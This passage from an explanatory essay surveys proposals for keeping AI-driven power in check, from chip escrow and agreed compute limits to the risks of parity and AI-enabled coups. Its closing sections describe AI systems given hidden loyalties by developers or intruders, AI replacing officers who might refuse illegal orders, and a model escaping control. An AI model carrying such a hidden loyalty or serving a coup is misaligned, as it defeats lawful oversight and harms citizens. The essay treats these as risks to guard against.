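*Tying hands* means arranging a penalty that falls only if the government breaks its promise. In the same example, a penalty above 100 would make even the aggressive government keep its word, so the rival wouldn't need to know which kind of government it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if their country gained from it. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but an earlier bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by automated weapons might involve no service members and end within a week.

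A deposit, or *escrow*, could supply a more concrete penalty. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest warn that a deposit that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country made rich by advanced AI, and that a country strong enough to crush its rival might take the deposit back by force. But it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same moment, which is harder than striking only one.

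The most ambitious option is *foreclosure*, in which the leader makes domination impossible for itself. It might build weapons that fire only after an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help conquer anyone. Rivals would have to verify that these systems worked and that the leader had no others in secret. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and each generation of AI would have to pass the restriction on to the next. A restriction that nobody could remove would also be dangerous if its designers had made a mistake.

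Patell and Guest think a rival is hardest to convince of American restraint when it is certain that the United States will become dominant. Suppose the rival would lose 100 units of value under American domination and 20 in a preventive war, so that it fights if it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. That chance depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it. If the rival is sure of the first two, American promises have to bring its estimate of the third below 20 percent. If it thinks each of the first two is only 50 percent likely, an estimate below 80 percent is enough to keep the peace. Promises of restraint are therefore most useful early, while it is still unclear who will lead.

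### Agreed limits on development

States could instead agree not to build the systems that would give anyone such an advantage. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which governments ban training runs above a set amount of computation. They would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems.

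The limit would not remain effective by itself. Training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more today. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 120 after four years. At the fast end, it would need about three after two years, too few for any inspector to find. An agreement meant to last more than a few months would therefore also have to restrict some research, which is harder to verify than the location of a data centre.

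Such an agreement would also have to come early. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so a government could never prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous system. Until that system exists, inspectors mainly need to watch the large data centres that could train it, but afterwards they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly lists agreements to share power after the arrival of human-level AI among the solutions that people cannot leave to a future superintelligence.

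Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the abilities an agreement would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of secret work. The monitoring Barnett proposes is meant to address the suspicion but not the military demand. MIRI's essay suggests combining deterrence with an agreement by threatening sabotage over chip factories and large data centres, which are easier to see than automated research. This would require states to act much earlier and give up more of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to lead to inspections and enforceable agreements, so the two sides disagree mostly about where to set the limit.

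In another plan, *AI 2040*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine the United States and China being so transparent about their AI research that neither feels it must race, according to Lawfare. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that even with this slowdown the economy would roughly double every year and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

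The table compares the proposals. The last column is partly interpretation, since few of these writers say exactly how their scheme would end.

| Proposal | Who restrains whom | What a breach would bring | When the restraint ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | Major powers restrain each other | Damage to the AI project, then wider attacks | When a state can hide or protect its project, or finish it between strikes |
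| Rules built into chips | Participating states restrain each other | Chips that refuse to run, or others leaving too | When a state has made enough unrestricted chips |
| Parity among companies | A government restrains its leading company | Limits on computing power, or forced sharing | When the government depends on the company or wants its lead |
| Restraint by the leader | The leader restrains itself, with help from whoever holds its deposit | Loss of the deposit or of key weapons | When the deposit no longer matters or the leader can take it back |
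| Agreed limits | Signatories restrain each other and their own developers | Sanctions, sabotage or a new race | When a few chips can train a dangerous system |

Most of these restraints would weaken as AI improved, though agreed limits have the advantage of slowing the changes that would undermine them. Smaller countries have little part in any of the proposals. Kenya, for example, could sign an agreement or look after another country's chips, but it could not sabotage an American or Chinese project. Two equal powers might also agree to ignore Kenya.

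### Would parity be safe?

Parity can make a race more dangerous. Suppose a company could save two months by skipping safety tests. If it leads by six months, it would finish first either way. If it leads by one month and its rival might skip the tests, it could lose the race by running them. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that it also grows as the teams learn more about each other's progress. The second result is a problem for proposals that rely on openness, but it applies to teams that learn how close the race is and cannot agree to slow down. Inspections that enforce a common limit would remove much of the reason to hurry.

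Some weapons also become more dangerous as more actors have them. An engineered virus may be easier to release than to stop, and whoever releases it may remain unknown or not care about retaliation. If each holder had a 1 percent chance of using such a weapon in any year, the chance of its use within ten years would be 18 percent with two holders and 63 percent with ten. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want parity only among major powers, and would keep advanced chips and the most capable models away from terrorists.

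In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that measures to prevent the spread of AI can make the world more fragile. If weak models spread first, people can build defences that improve along with them, but they will have had no practice if the first model to escape control is very strong. Cotra questioned his assumption that defenders would keep up. They may well do so against computer viruses, because companies can patch software within days, but vaccines take much longer to make and distribute.

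Parity between states also does not protect citizens from their own rulers, who could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Aarne and Petrie write that if a country's armed forces are largely AI, whoever controls those systems in practice controls the country. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. If such a regime's nuclear weapons and AI made it the equal of any foreign power, outsiders could not remove it either.

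In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could seize power this way. They emphasise three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Developers or intruders could give systems a hidden loyalty that persists after the army adopts them. A few people could have sole access to systems that are very good at planning, hacking or persuasion.

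A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. If a plot needs 50 officers, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of warning somebody, the chance of at least one warning is 92 percent. If AI systems do the work of 45 of them, the chance falls to 23 percent. In South Korea in 2024 and Brazil in 2022, plans failed partly because officers would not carry them out.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to prohibit their systems from assisting in coups, outside experts to look for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most capable AI. A legislature or court with its own systems could check what the government's systems were doing. Like Madison's separation of powers, this would do little if one party controlled every body with access. Aarne and Petrie suggest that guarantees built into hardware could help keep military AI under lawful civilian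 control. The chips might, for example, block an order to use force at home unless a court had approved it. The protection would depend on who appoints the judges and who can change the rule.
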